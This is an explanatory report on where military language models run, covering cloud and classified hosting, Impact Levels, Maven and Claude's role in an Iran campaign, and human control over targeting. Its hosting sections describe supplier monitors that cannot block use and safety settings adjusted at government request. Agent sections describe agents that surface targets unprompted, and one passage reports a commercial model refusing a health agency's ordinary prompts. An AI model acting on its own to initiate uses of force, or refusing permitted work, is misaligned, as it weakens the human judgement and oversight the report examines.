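# Where military language models run, and what that means for human control over the use of force

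## What is a military language model, and what is human control over force?

A military language model is a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, that an armed force uses. Militaries use these models to write and search documents, analyse intelligence, plan operations and help choose targets. The best-documented ones are commercial products that office workers and programmers also use. They are military mostly because they work with secret documents, connect to other military software and run on computers that cannot be reached from the public internet.

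Human control over force, an older subject, concerns who decides to fire a weapon and at what, and whether that person could realistically have decided otherwise. Both subjects were part of a public dispute in 2026. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its model in fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense) labelled the company a supply chain risk. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced its own Pentagon deal within hours. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* recounts that OpenAI based its promise about autonomous weapons on its models running in the cloud and never on the weapon itself.

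### The model and the system around it

A language model takes in text, called the prompt, and produces more text one small piece at a time. At each step it computes how likely every possible next piece is, picks one and adds it to the text. Engineers train the model by running enormous amounts of text through it and adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions improve. Further training gets it to follow instructions and decline some requests. The weights are stored as files, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. Ordinary use does not change the weights, so what a model produces about this morning's fighting depends on what someone puts in the prompt.

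The surrounding software fills the prompt. It typically puts standing instructions ahead of the user's question, then searches a store of documents and pastes in the passages that seem relevant. It may also offer the model tools, which the model uses by writing a command in a fixed format, such as a database query. Ordinary software carries out the command and returns the result as more text. Filters can block forbidden questions and answers. Tools matter most for the use of force because they turn the model's text into actions. The mechanism that runs a database search could also send a message or give a drone its next task, if somebody has connected it to those systems.

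The Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main software for AI-assisted targeting, gathers satellite images, drone video, radar and written reports on one map. A separate layer, made by the data company Palantir, connects it to a language model. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists three tools in that layer. One lets users ask questions about documents they upload, another gives assistants access to the organisation's information and tools, and the third lets staff build functions on top of a language model without writing code. The language model was Claude. Separate image-recognition models, which are not language models, find vehicles in the video.

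### The vocabulary of hosting

Hosting, or deployment architecture, means where a model runs, on whose machines, and which filters, logs and update channels surround it. In the simplest case, the model runs in the supplier's own cloud and users send it prompts over a network. A classified cloud is a set of data centres, cut off from the public internet, that a commercial cloud company runs for secret government data. An air-gapped system has no network connection to anything outside it, including the supplier.

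The edge is the part of a network at or near the point of use, such as a field server, a vehicle or a drone. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, both former Pentagon advisers on autonomy, use the term more narrowly. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, they define edge deployment as running an AI system locally on a battlefield platform such as a weapon.

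An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, run and retrain, so its maker has no technical control over where it is used. The safety stack is the safety training, filters, monitoring and staff review that a supplier uses to prevent misuse. Many of the filters are classifiers, smaller programs that label a prompt or an answer as allowed or not. Safety training is part of the weights, so a copy includes it, at least until someone retrains the model. The other parts are separate from the weights and are not copied with them.

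Moving a model between these places takes considerable work. CSIS quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, as saying the department could not simply swap Claude for a rival because it had integrated only one supplier's model into its classified systems, and adding others was slow.

### From a possible target to a damage report

American doctrine divides an attack on an unexpected target into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Officers call this sequence the kill chain. Text-based software could be used in most of these steps. The descriptions below follow the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*.

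| Step | What staff and sensors do | Openings for text-based software |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Detect something that may be a target | Search and summarise reports; look for patterns in lists of detections |
| Fix | Confirm what it is and exactly where it is | Bring together reports about the same object |
| Track | Keep continuous watch on it | Few; this is mostly sensor work |
| Target | Choose an effect and a weapon, estimate harm to civilians, check the law and the no-strike list, obtain approval | Draft options, suggest munitions, look up rules, prepare the request for approval |
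| Engage | Confirm that the target is hostile and send the order to the weapon's operator | Format or relay the order |
| Assess | Compare the result with the intended effect | Draft the damage assessment and the after-action report |

The legal checks and the approval happen in the fourth step, which the Air Force says can take the longest because it has the most requirements. A commander in a hurry also has the most to gain from speeding up this step, and the doctrine suggests doing its tasks in parallel with other steps. When an armed drone finds its own target, the steps can nearly merge, and the crew may fire without a lengthy approval process.

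Most of a campaign's planned strikes go through what the Air Force calls deliberate targeting, in which staff usually begin detailed planning 72 hours or more before the day of the attack, using target lists that other people have compiled. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, therefore uses a wider cycle of four phases: setting goals, identifying targets, executing the mission and assessing the result. The weapon is fired in the third phase, but the decision to fire it can originate in any of the first three.

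The wider view of human control suits language models better, because most of their reported uses come before a weapon is fired. Blanchard and Bruun cite language models for planning attacks, and an American start-up that advertised a chatbot to help choose the munition for a given target. CSIS cites a former Maven technology chief who described models that take in thousands of detections from image software, find patterns in them over time and help analysts develop courses of action.

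### Advice and autonomy

All of those are examples of decision support, in which a system informs or recommends and a person formally makes the decision. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. A remotely piloted drone is not one, however advanced it is. An autonomous weapon does not need AI, and some classifications include landmines.

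For Blanchard and Bruun, the important difference between autonomous weapons and decision support is how an error leads to harm. If the software mistakes a civilian for a combatant, an autonomous weapon will attack unless something stops it, while decision support leads to harm only if a person accepts the mistake and acts on it. The human decision is also of a different kind, because whoever activates an autonomous weapon approves a general description of targets, which the weapon later applies to particular people or objects. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) points out that this person does not know beforehand whom or what the weapon will hit, or when and where.

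The line is less clear in the field than on paper. The Patriot air-defence missile system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage a target the system has detected, and an automatic mode, in which it fires without an operator's decision. Both modes use the same hardware. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that a system's category can depend on configuration and orders as much as on the machine.

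Networks further blur the line between a weapon and the software that supports it. In September 2026 a group of government experts, meeting under the UN convention on conventional weapons, agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapon systems. It covers weapons and other technology "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without any action by the operator. Aurel Sari argues in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that, read literally, this could cover a distant sensor or analysis program merely because it can feed data to a weapon. The group's chair maintained that the wording meant the same as earlier, tighter drafts. Horowitz and Kahn take the opposite view of targeting software, writing that decision-support systems "are not weapon systems". If Sari's reading prevailed, a language model in a data centre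 might count as part of a weapon even if the model's supplier had never seen that weapon.

Horowitz and Kahn are doubtful about putting language models on the weapon itself. They argue that edge deployment calls for narrow, well-bounded functions, and that a general-purpose model adds a great deal of testing for a benefit that is not yet clear.

### In, on and out of the loop

People usually describe the human role by its position relative to a loop. With a human in the loop, a person must start or approve each action. With a human on the loop, the system acts while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the system acts without further human intervention.

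The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) sets out how the US military applies these terms to weapons. A weapon counts as "in the loop", or semi-autonomous, if it engages only targets that an operator has selected. That includes fire-and-forget missiles. In Schneider's interview *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Horowitz describes a pilot who launches a missile at what the pilot believes is an enemy radar. Partway through its flight, the missile switches on its seeker, detects a radar and destroys it. Nobody supervises the missile after launch, and the radar might be on the roof of a school. A shipboard Phalanx gun can shoot down incoming missiles by algorithm once an operator switches that mode on. It counts as autonomous even if the operator stays beside it and can override it.

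The human role in targeting may be changing. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 but did not publish. The doctrine describes a future move from systems in which a human initiates actions to systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Asked about it, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. These statements can both be true, because the official was describing current practice. US policy on weapons sets a separate standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not require a person to approve each engagement. Many other states and campaigners want a stricter test, meaningful human control.

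### What a person needs for control to be real

A person can be in the loop and still have no influence on the outcome. The ICRC holds that the people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack must themselves judge whether it is lawful, and that they remain accountable for that judgment. To make it, they need information, time, understanding and the power to refuse.

Information means access to the facts behind a recommendation as well as the recommendation itself. Someone who reads only a model's summary cannot tell what it left out. Even the full file may be wrong, as it was before the American strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab, which killed an estimated 120 children. The school building had once belonged to the military base next door. According to the Pentagon's preliminary investigation, as reported by Defense One (2026), the two were fenced off from each other sometime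 between 2013 and 2016, and the Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change. A reviewer relying on the agency's file would probably not have noticed the error.

Defense One blames speed, arguing that Maven let targeting move faster than people could validate each step. It infers this from the outcome, but a stale record can also go uncorrected in a slow process. CSIS says Maven speeds up decisions without loss of rigour, but gives no error rates to support this.

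The shortage of time is easier to show. CSIS reports that the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, or about one every 86 seconds. Many people worked in parallel, and staff had presumably vetted many of the targets beforehand, so the average is a poor guide to how long anyone spent on a particular target. But at that rate, giving each strike half an hour of one person's fresh attention would require at least 21 people working around the clock without a break. Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander in the region, wrote in a post quoted by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, that humans will always make the final decisions and that AI can turn work that took hours or days into seconds.

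Understanding a system means knowing what it does well and how it goes wrong. This is hard with AI because its failures can be unpredictable and difficult to notice, and a language model's false answers also read as smoothly as its true ones. Pentagon policy requires weapons with autonomy to have controls that trained operators can readily understand, but it does not cover software that is not a weapon system. At the UN, the experts' text of September 2026 affirmed the need for human control and judgement, but Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) records that its references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability were removed.

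The power to refuse depends partly on rank and orders, because an officer must have the authority to say no or "not yet". It also depends on technology, since a weapon that has lost its radio link cannot receive a command to stop. Psychology matters too, because people tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, a habit researchers call automation bias. Blanchard and Bruun warn that this bias can turn the human into a passive approver, and they want safeguards for decision support to focus on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard the software's output. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, doubts that this is enough. In the institute's *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military*, Khlaaf sees little reason to think that people who double-check an AI's work can catch every mistake.

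Officials and suppliers usually decide where a model will run long before anyone faces a decision to use force. A field server without a network connection cannot receive this morning's correction to a no-strike list, so its users lose information. But the size of a targeting staff, and the freedom of its junior members to object, seem to depend little on whether the model runs in a distant data centre or in the back of a truck. Which of the four conditions does hosting affect, and how much?

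## What do armed forces use language models for?

Where a language model runs matters more for some uses than for others, and soldiers and officials mostly use them for paperwork. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's office portal, has about two million users, while the Maven targeting system has tens of thousands. Both use the same kinds of model, and some office tools are more closely connected to the use of force than they appear.

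### Office work

The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil in December 2025 with a government version of Google's Gemini. On 31 August 2026 it added ChatGPT Mil, a version of OpenAI's chatbot, and a government edition of Grok, the model from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Officials had also planned to include Claude, but Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that the dispute with Anthropic ended that plan.

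All three models are cleared for Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's highest security grade for cloud systems that hold sensitive but unclassified data, so users may not give them secret material. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that ChatGPT Mil keeps its users' data inside its own environment and that OpenAI does not train models on it.

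The Department of War (the Pentagon) says ChatGPT Mil is for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. Vincent gives the example of filling in travel forms. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) describes officials using AI to write reports for Congress, a more sensitive use because Congress relies on such reports to oversee the department. An official quoted in Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) preferred Gemini for searching and ChatGPT for writing.

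The user figures have grown quickly, but they don't all measure the same thing. In June Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said that 1.5 million people were using AI every day, up from 80,000 users in December (DefenseScoop, 2026). Two weeks later the department's AI office (CDAO, 2026) reported that 1.6 million people had used the portal at least once, entering "tens of millions" of prompts over six months. That is at most about 60 prompts per person, or one every three days, so Michael's "every day" can hardly be right. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gives better evidence of regular use, because its figure covers a single week in September. None of these numbers measures quality, which *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026) treats as an open question.

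Staff also build agents on the portal. An agent is a language model that software runs repeatedly, with tools such as a search engine or an email program, until the model has finished a task of several steps. In *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, told Congress in May that the portal had 60,000 agents. Some search the legal code, and others give "real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict". A soldier who asked such an agent whether a building is a lawful target would be using an office product to help make a decision about force.

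In October 2026 the Pentagon ordered a pilot project that could also have effects beyond office work. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) describes a plan to let an AI system help decide how secret a document is. If the trial works, the system is to become the single reference for the department's original classification decisions, which designated officials have made until now. The plan is attractive because the department has a paper backlog of roughly 140 million pages. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, worries that the system could give a sensitive document too low a classification and that nobody would notice before it was shared. The classification also determines which networks may hold a document, and therefore which models may read it. The Pentagon did not immediately say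 which models the pilot would use.

### Intelligence and cyber work

In intelligence, too, armed forces use language models mainly to read. CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war* quotes a source familiar with Claude's military capabilities, who said it was mainly used to sift large numbers of intelligence reports, find patterns and summarise the results. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, suggested why the military wants this. He said in an interview quoted by CSIS that before such systems, staff spent 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it.

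Language models also help apply the rules for sharing intelligence. Before American officers can pass a report to an ally, someone has to check what the disclosure policy allows, and this check is notoriously slow. Maven has a tool for it, with a policy library that runs on a language model. Stanley also described a plan for translation in which regional data centres would adapt models to local needs, such as the dialects in intercepted communications from the Middle East.

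Less is publicly known about cyber work. CBS News reports that an internal Pentagon memo hinted at uses of Claude in cyber warfare, missile defence and nuclear weapons. Those uses could range from writing attack code to summarising maintenance records. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) mentions work with DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, to help people who protect networks. Models may also write some of the military's own software. CSIS thinks the government may use coding agents to build and test parts of Maven, though neither the government nor its suppliers have confirmed this.

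### Operational planning

Military planners produce courses of action, which are options for reaching a goal with the forces at hand. Small choices affect one another. In Defense One's *INDOPACOM was all in on Anthropic. Now it’s working to adjust* (2026), Bob Stephenson, the resources director at U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, gave the example of sending a ship to launch a missile. Staff must know whether the ship has the fuel to get there and back, whether the launcher works and where the crew can reload. Stephenson wants AI agents to track all of these details at once.

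The command's best-known attempt is Thunderforge. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, gave the data company Scale AI a prototype contract for it. Thunderforge combines Scale's agents, the weapons maker Anduril's Lattice software and a Microsoft language model (DefenseScoop, 2025). It is designed to pair a language model with simulation so that staff can test a proposed plan before they adopt it. The command scheduled Thunderforge for Pacific Sentry, a spring 2025 exercise in which headquarters staff fight a simulated enemy. Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025) gives no speeds or error rates.

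The U.S. Air Force has published both for a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Each sprint lasts about two weeks. In the second, software developers watched crews plan by hand, built tools for them, and then compared crews with and without the tools. Six company teams and one military team took part. The task was to choose the best available weapon for a target that someone had already identified. The third sprint covered longer plans with several linked actions and included American, Canadian and British operators.

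| Sprint | People alone | AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 2, summer 2025 | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds; accuracy similar to people's |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | About 19 minutes; 48% of plans viable | Under a minute; 97% viable for the best tool |

The speeds for DASH 2 come from Major General Robert Claude. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), he adds that some of the machine's plans contained subtle errors and would not have worked. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gives the example of a tool that might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloudy skies. Such errors are consistent with the official finding of similar accuracy, because people also produce plans that would fail, and did so about half the time in DASH 3.

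Volume may be a bigger problem than accuracy. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, two suppliers in the DASH 2 experiment each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in one hour. One tool's recommendations were 70 per cent valid before a possible fix. At that rate, 6,000 solutions would include 1,800 invalid ones, and a person checking one a minute would need 100 hours to review all 6,000. Nobody will do that, so software will have to rank the solutions as well as generate them, and people will look at the top few.

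The 97 per cent from DASH 3 is the best tool's result, while the 48 per cent describes typical human performance. Henley also reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the simulation could not fully include weather, so organisers added closed airfields and delays by hand. Weather had caused problems for a tool in the previous sprint. The organisers saw no hallucinations (confident false outputs), but the Air Force has not said which of the tools used language models. DASH is good evidence that software can plan quickly, but weaker evidence about language models. Henley's account of a 2026 sprint, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, describes a government-owned interface that lets the Air Force plug in competing tools, but gives no comparable results.

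The main obstacle to using AI for everyday planning may be access to data. Researchers at CSET studied how AI could help with ammunition resupply and the daily air plan. In both cases, writing the software was easier than getting the data, much of which sat in individual units' slides and spreadsheets, where no central system could read it.

### Maven, and what a language model adds

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded more video than analysts could watch. Google worked on it first and left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over soon afterwards. The Maven Smart System that grew out of the project had more than 50,000 users in May 2026, according to Stanley. (CSIS's estimate of about 80,000 projects an earlier growth rate forward.)

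Maven's older image-recognition software draws a yellow box around anything that looks like a vehicle or a launcher, and a person confirms or corrects the label. The user can then click on the object to see which aircraft or missiles are nearby and compare them by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can also send the order and watch the result. Stanley said staff used to move this information by hand between eight or nine systems.

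Those changes alone saved a great deal of labour. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven performed as well as a cell of more than 2,000 had during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Advocates of military AI often cite this result, but Claude contributed little or nothing to it, since Palantir only announced Claude for classified networks in November 2024.

An image recognition program outputs a label, a place and a time for each object it detects. A language model can read informants' reports alongside these detections, answer questions about both in ordinary English, such as why three trucks matter, and draft a plan. In one Palantir example that CSIS describes, drone sensors send their detections to Maven, and an agent turns them into suggestions for what to do next. An anonymous official quoted in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* said that language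 models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. This claim is best treated as an insider's impression, because it comes without a description of how the gains were measured.

The amount of text the models handle is better documented. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reports that users consumed 20 billion tokens a day during the Iran war. A token is a piece of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word. For 50,000 users, that is about 300,000 words each per day, far more than anyone could type or read. Most of it must have been documents and sensor records that software fed to the models, along with text that agents produced while working out an answer.

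### One target, from report to approval

No public record shows every prompt and decision involved in taking a real target through Maven. The invented case below follows the published demonstrations and the Air Force's targeting steps.

An intercepted message mentions a missile launcher at a disused brickworks. An intelligence analyst starting a shift asks a language model what is new in the district. The model writes a short summary linking the message to three older reports. The analyst decides the site is worth a closer look and requests drone video. Image software draws a box around a long vehicle under a shed roof, and the analyst has to decide whether it is a launcher.

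If the analyst thinks so, they ask the model what else the files contain about the brickworks. The model runs a search and writes that similar vehicles arrived on four of the last ten nights. The analyst and a superior decide whether to nominate the site, which means formally proposing it as a target.

An ordinary ranking program now lists the aircraft and missiles that could reach the brickworks. The language model turns the list into written options with reasons for each, and a planner picks one or asks for more. Other staff estimate the harm to civilians and check the no-strike list, and a military lawyer gives an opinion. The model may look up rules for them and draft the request for approval. The commander approves the request, refuses it or sends it back with questions. If it is approved, the order goes to a unit, and the model isn't needed again until staff write the damage report.

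People make every formal decision in this story, but the model selected what went into the first summary. Suppose a fourth report said that displaced families were sleeping in the brickworks' office, and the model left it out. The analyst, the planner, the lawyer and the commander could then all approve the strike because of the same omission. Their approvals count as four checks only if at least one of them goes back to the original reports. The legal review may also be less separate from AI than it seems. According to the Brennan Center, the Pentagon has reportedly used AI in Iran to evaluate whether targeting is legal.

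### Claude in the Iran war

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. The American part, Operation Epic Fury, hit more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. Accounts of what Claude did inside Maven during the campaign vary a good deal.

In the most modest account, a CBS News source said that Claude mainly sifted and summarised intelligence and that people ran the targeting process. Anthropic's terms for government customers allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence but required humans to make any decision on a target. According to The Decoder, the *Washington Post* went further and reported that the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) makes a still stronger claim, that the military used Claude through Maven to generate and rank roughly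 1,000 targets in the first day.

That last version seems to conflate two figures. In the *Post*'s report, as The News International reprints it, 1,000 is the number of targets American forces struck in the first 24 hours. The "hundreds" of suggested targets came from the whole Maven system, including its image software and ranking programs, and there is no public figure for how many, if any, began with the language model. It is well established that Claude ran inside Maven during the campaign, and there is decent evidence that it summarised intelligence for people who were choosing targets. It has not been proven that Claude nominated targets itself.

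IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Says Elon Musk's Grok Helped Deliver 2,000 Iran Strikes* reports that the Pentagon's AI chief credited Grok with a role in 2,000 strikes over 96 hours. But CBS News reported in March that Claude was the only large AI system working on the Pentagon's classified networks, and Michael said at the time that the department had depended on a single supplier. At least one of these accounts must be incomplete. The statement about Grok also came with the argument that keeping Grok running was a matter of national security, which is a reason to treat the statement with caution.

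Claims about speed need similar care. Stanley told Congress that Maven and a related data platform had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds", but also that the time to synchronise targeting across the region had fallen from weeks to hours. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS News that preparing the next strike might take under four hours. The "seconds" can therefore only describe part of the process, perhaps running a search or listing options.

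Critics blamed reliance on AI for targeting errors and civilian deaths, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The White House maintained that every target was a legitimate military one. Settling this dispute would require a record of what the software produced for particular strikes. CBS News could not establish whether Claude had played any part in the most notorious strike, on the school in Minab.

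By then the Pentagon was looking for other suppliers. Associated Press' *U.S. military reaches deals with 7 companies to use AI* (2026) reports that in May it accepted technology from Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX for classified networks. Kane and Chaudhry object that the department did not add testing staff or legal capacity to match. The new models arrived on those networks as Maven was taking on more kinds of work. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reports that in September the Pentagon was extending Maven to supplies, budgets and unit readiness, partly because the war had shown that planners needed a 90-day picture of their munitions.

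### Agents that search without being asked

In all the uses so far, somebody asks the model for something. The agents in Agent Network, which the Pentagon announced in June 2026, are instead meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and offer commanders options within seconds. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* names Palantir and a smaller company, Lumbra, as suppliers, and the American commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe as partners.

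The department says that the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". This is clear enough about striking, but less clear about selecting. If agents screen a hundred possible targets and show a commander three, the commander makes the formal choice, but the software has made most of the selection. Whether that is a problem depends on whether the commander can see the other 97 and has time to look at them.

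The announcement came on the same day that Bloomberg revealed the new targeting doctrine, which describes a future in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them. An agent that raises a target nobody asked about would be a small step in that direction. According to NDTV, the doctrine warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, but also says that future wars may require "completely autonomous systems".

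It is uncertain how much of Agent Network exists. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the Pentagon had missed its own July deadline for first demonstrations of its priority AI projects, which include Agent Network, and had said nothing about their status.

### Other armed forces

Israel has the clearest wartime use outside the United States. Five people familiar with the matter told the *Washington Post* that the Israeli military was also using Maven in the Iran war. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), which carried the report, also cites an Israeli official's count of more than 6,000 strikes on 3,400 targets by 11 March. But the article links Claude only to the American version of Maven. The system's maps and image recognition work without a language model, so a country can use Maven without using a language model for targeting.

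The same caution applies to NATO's use of Maven. The alliance's communications agency bought a NATO version in March 2025 and planned to have it running at NATO's operational command within 30 days, according to the encyclopedia entry *Project Maven*. CSIS counts NATO allies among Maven's current users.

The British examples mostly concern future systems. In September 2025 the British government announced a partnership with Palantir to develop AI for military decisions and targeting, and identified work worth up to £750 million over five years. British operators also tested planning tools in a simulated battle during DASH 3.

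The systems for Ukraine that Stanley described to Congress belong largely to the country's backers. The United States, NATO and the European Union share a digital workspace for coordinating military aid and training, and American officials helped build a registry that tracks weapons and logistics. Stanley did not describe either system as a language model.

There is more evidence that China's military buys AI than that it uses it. A 2025 study by the intelligence company Strider Technologies and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, found Chinese companies developing AI for decision-making and combat simulation. Some had already made sales to parts of the People's Liberation Army. These sales show what the military wants to try, but not whether any officer has relied on the products to plan an operation.

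## Where can a military language model run, and who controls what?

Whether a language model fills in travel forms or summarises reports for a targeting staff, it runs on a computer that somebody operates. Armed forces have five main choices. They can send prompts to a supplier's government cloud, put a copy of the supplier's model inside a classified cloud, buy an air-gapped data centre, run an open-weight model on their own servers, or load a model onto a field server or device.

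Before anyone discusses weapons, security rules usually limit where a military language model can run. Secret documents are not allowed in an ordinary commercial cloud, so a model that uses them must run on the systems that hold them.

### Impact Levels

The Pentagon grades cloud services by the sensitivity of the data they may hold. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the department's network, sets these grades, called Impact Levels. Its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) defines four: 2, 4, 5 and 6. FedScoop's *DISA releases new cloud security requirement guide* reports that the agency dropped levels 1 and 3 from an older scheme of six.

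| Level | Data | Who may share the cloud | Usual connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public information and other unclassified data of low sensitivity | Anyone | The internet |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information: sensitive but not secret, including data that directly supports operations | Mainly government bodies and their contractors | The Pentagon's unclassified network |
| 5 | Controlled information that needs more protection, and unclassified national security systems | Federal agencies and contractors working for them | The Pentagon's unclassified network |
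| 6 | Classified information up to Secret | Federal agencies and contractors running Secret systems | The Pentagon's Secret network |

The requirements change most from Level 5 to Level 6. A Level 6 cloud must be a closed, self-contained environment in a building approved for classified work, and the systems that manage it must be inside too. DISA expects this cloud to be a separate, close copy of the company's commercial cloud. A language model must also be copied into it. The rules for Level 5 are less settled. One passage of the guide requires physical separation from customers outside the federal government, while another accepts separation by software. DISA has marked the first passage for revision.

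The guide only covers information up to Secret, but the Pentagon's May 2026 deals for classified networks also cover an "Impact Level 7". DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) describes Level 7 as the grade for top secret and other highly sensitive material. Oracle joined the deals as the eighth company, and DefenseScoop could not establish whether all eight already had permission to operate at these levels.

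An Impact Level covers how data is protected and does not limit what a model may do with it, so a Level 6 cloud can host a payroll assistant or a targeting tool. A cloud service needs two approvals. DISA authorises the service, and then the military organisation that wants to use it accepts the risk to its own mission.

### In the supplier's cloud

GenAI.mil, at Level 5, is the main American example of models in a government cloud. The supplier or its cloud partner operates the service, so the operator can change the model or its filters much as it would for any other customer, as far as the contract allows.

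The Pentagon owns the data its users put into such a cloud, and the provider may use that data only as the contract permits. The Pentagon should also have sole control of the encryption keys for stored data. This protects the disks, but a model can't work on scrambled text. While it is computing an answer, the prompt normally has to be readable in the server's memory, and at that moment confidentiality depends on the operator's staff and access controls. (Some newer chips can shield data even then.)

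By default, DISA lets the provider keep ownership of the logs its service generates about customers' use, and the contract determines which of them the military receives. An investigator trying to reconstruct what output a planning staff received from a model six months ago could therefore depend on a clause that got little attention when the contract was signed.

### A supplier's model in a classified cloud

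The Pentagon has used Claude Gov, Anthropic's set of models for national security customers, since March 2025, and Anthropic's lawsuit has made details of the arrangement public. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic only provides the model, either to the Pentagon or to a main contractor, and after that cannot see prompts, alter the model or shut it down.

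Claude Gov has weaker safeguards than the commercial version of Claude. The commercial version comes with software that monitors for harmful use in real time and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov's monitor records a risk score for each prompt, but it cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot read the scores. The model still has its safety training. Anthropic's usage policy also applies, though the court calls it a purely contractual limit that the company has no technical means to enforce.

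Using the wrong version can also cause trouble. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, was using the commercial model, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem.

Updating Claude Gov means replacing the whole model. Cloud companies and the Pentagon first test the new model on prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with answers from other models and from people. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests. S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon* reports that the government conceded at a hearing that it had no evidence Anthropic could install an update without the Pentagon's consent, though it said an audit was under way.

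OpenAI agreed to different terms for the same kind of network. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says that OpenAI keeps full discretion over its safety stack, runs and updates its own classifiers, and has security-cleared staff involved. Since a Level 6 cloud is closed, those staff would presumably have to do much of this work from inside it. OpenAI doesn't explain who would read an alert, or how quickly.

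Google reportedly gave up more control. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), citing The Information, reports that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. According to wording quoted by 9to5Google, Google will "assist in adjusting" them, so its engineers may still make the changes, but the government decides when.

So three suppliers can have models in classified clouds under three different arrangements for the filters. The evidence for these arrangements is uneven. A judge examined Anthropic's account, and the government did not rebut it. The other two accounts come from a company's own post and from press reports. According to the Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), sent in July, the Pentagon had released no meaningful information about the safeguards in its eight classified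 deals.

### The company in between

The Pentagon mostly used Claude through other companies' products. A 2024 news story, *Anthropic teams up with Palantir and AWS to sell AI*, describes the original arrangement, in which Claude ran within Palantir's software on Amazon's cloud at Level 6. Amazon supplied the machines, Anthropic the model, and Palantir the software that officers see.

Palantir is an integrator here, a contractor that joins other companies' products into one system. An integrator connects the model to the military's data, writes the standing instructions that precede each question, and decides which tools the model can operate. It typically also builds the screens on which people accept or reject a suggestion, and the software that records what they did. If a summary leaves out the report about displaced families in the brickworks, the reason may be that the integrator's search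 software never passed the report to the model.

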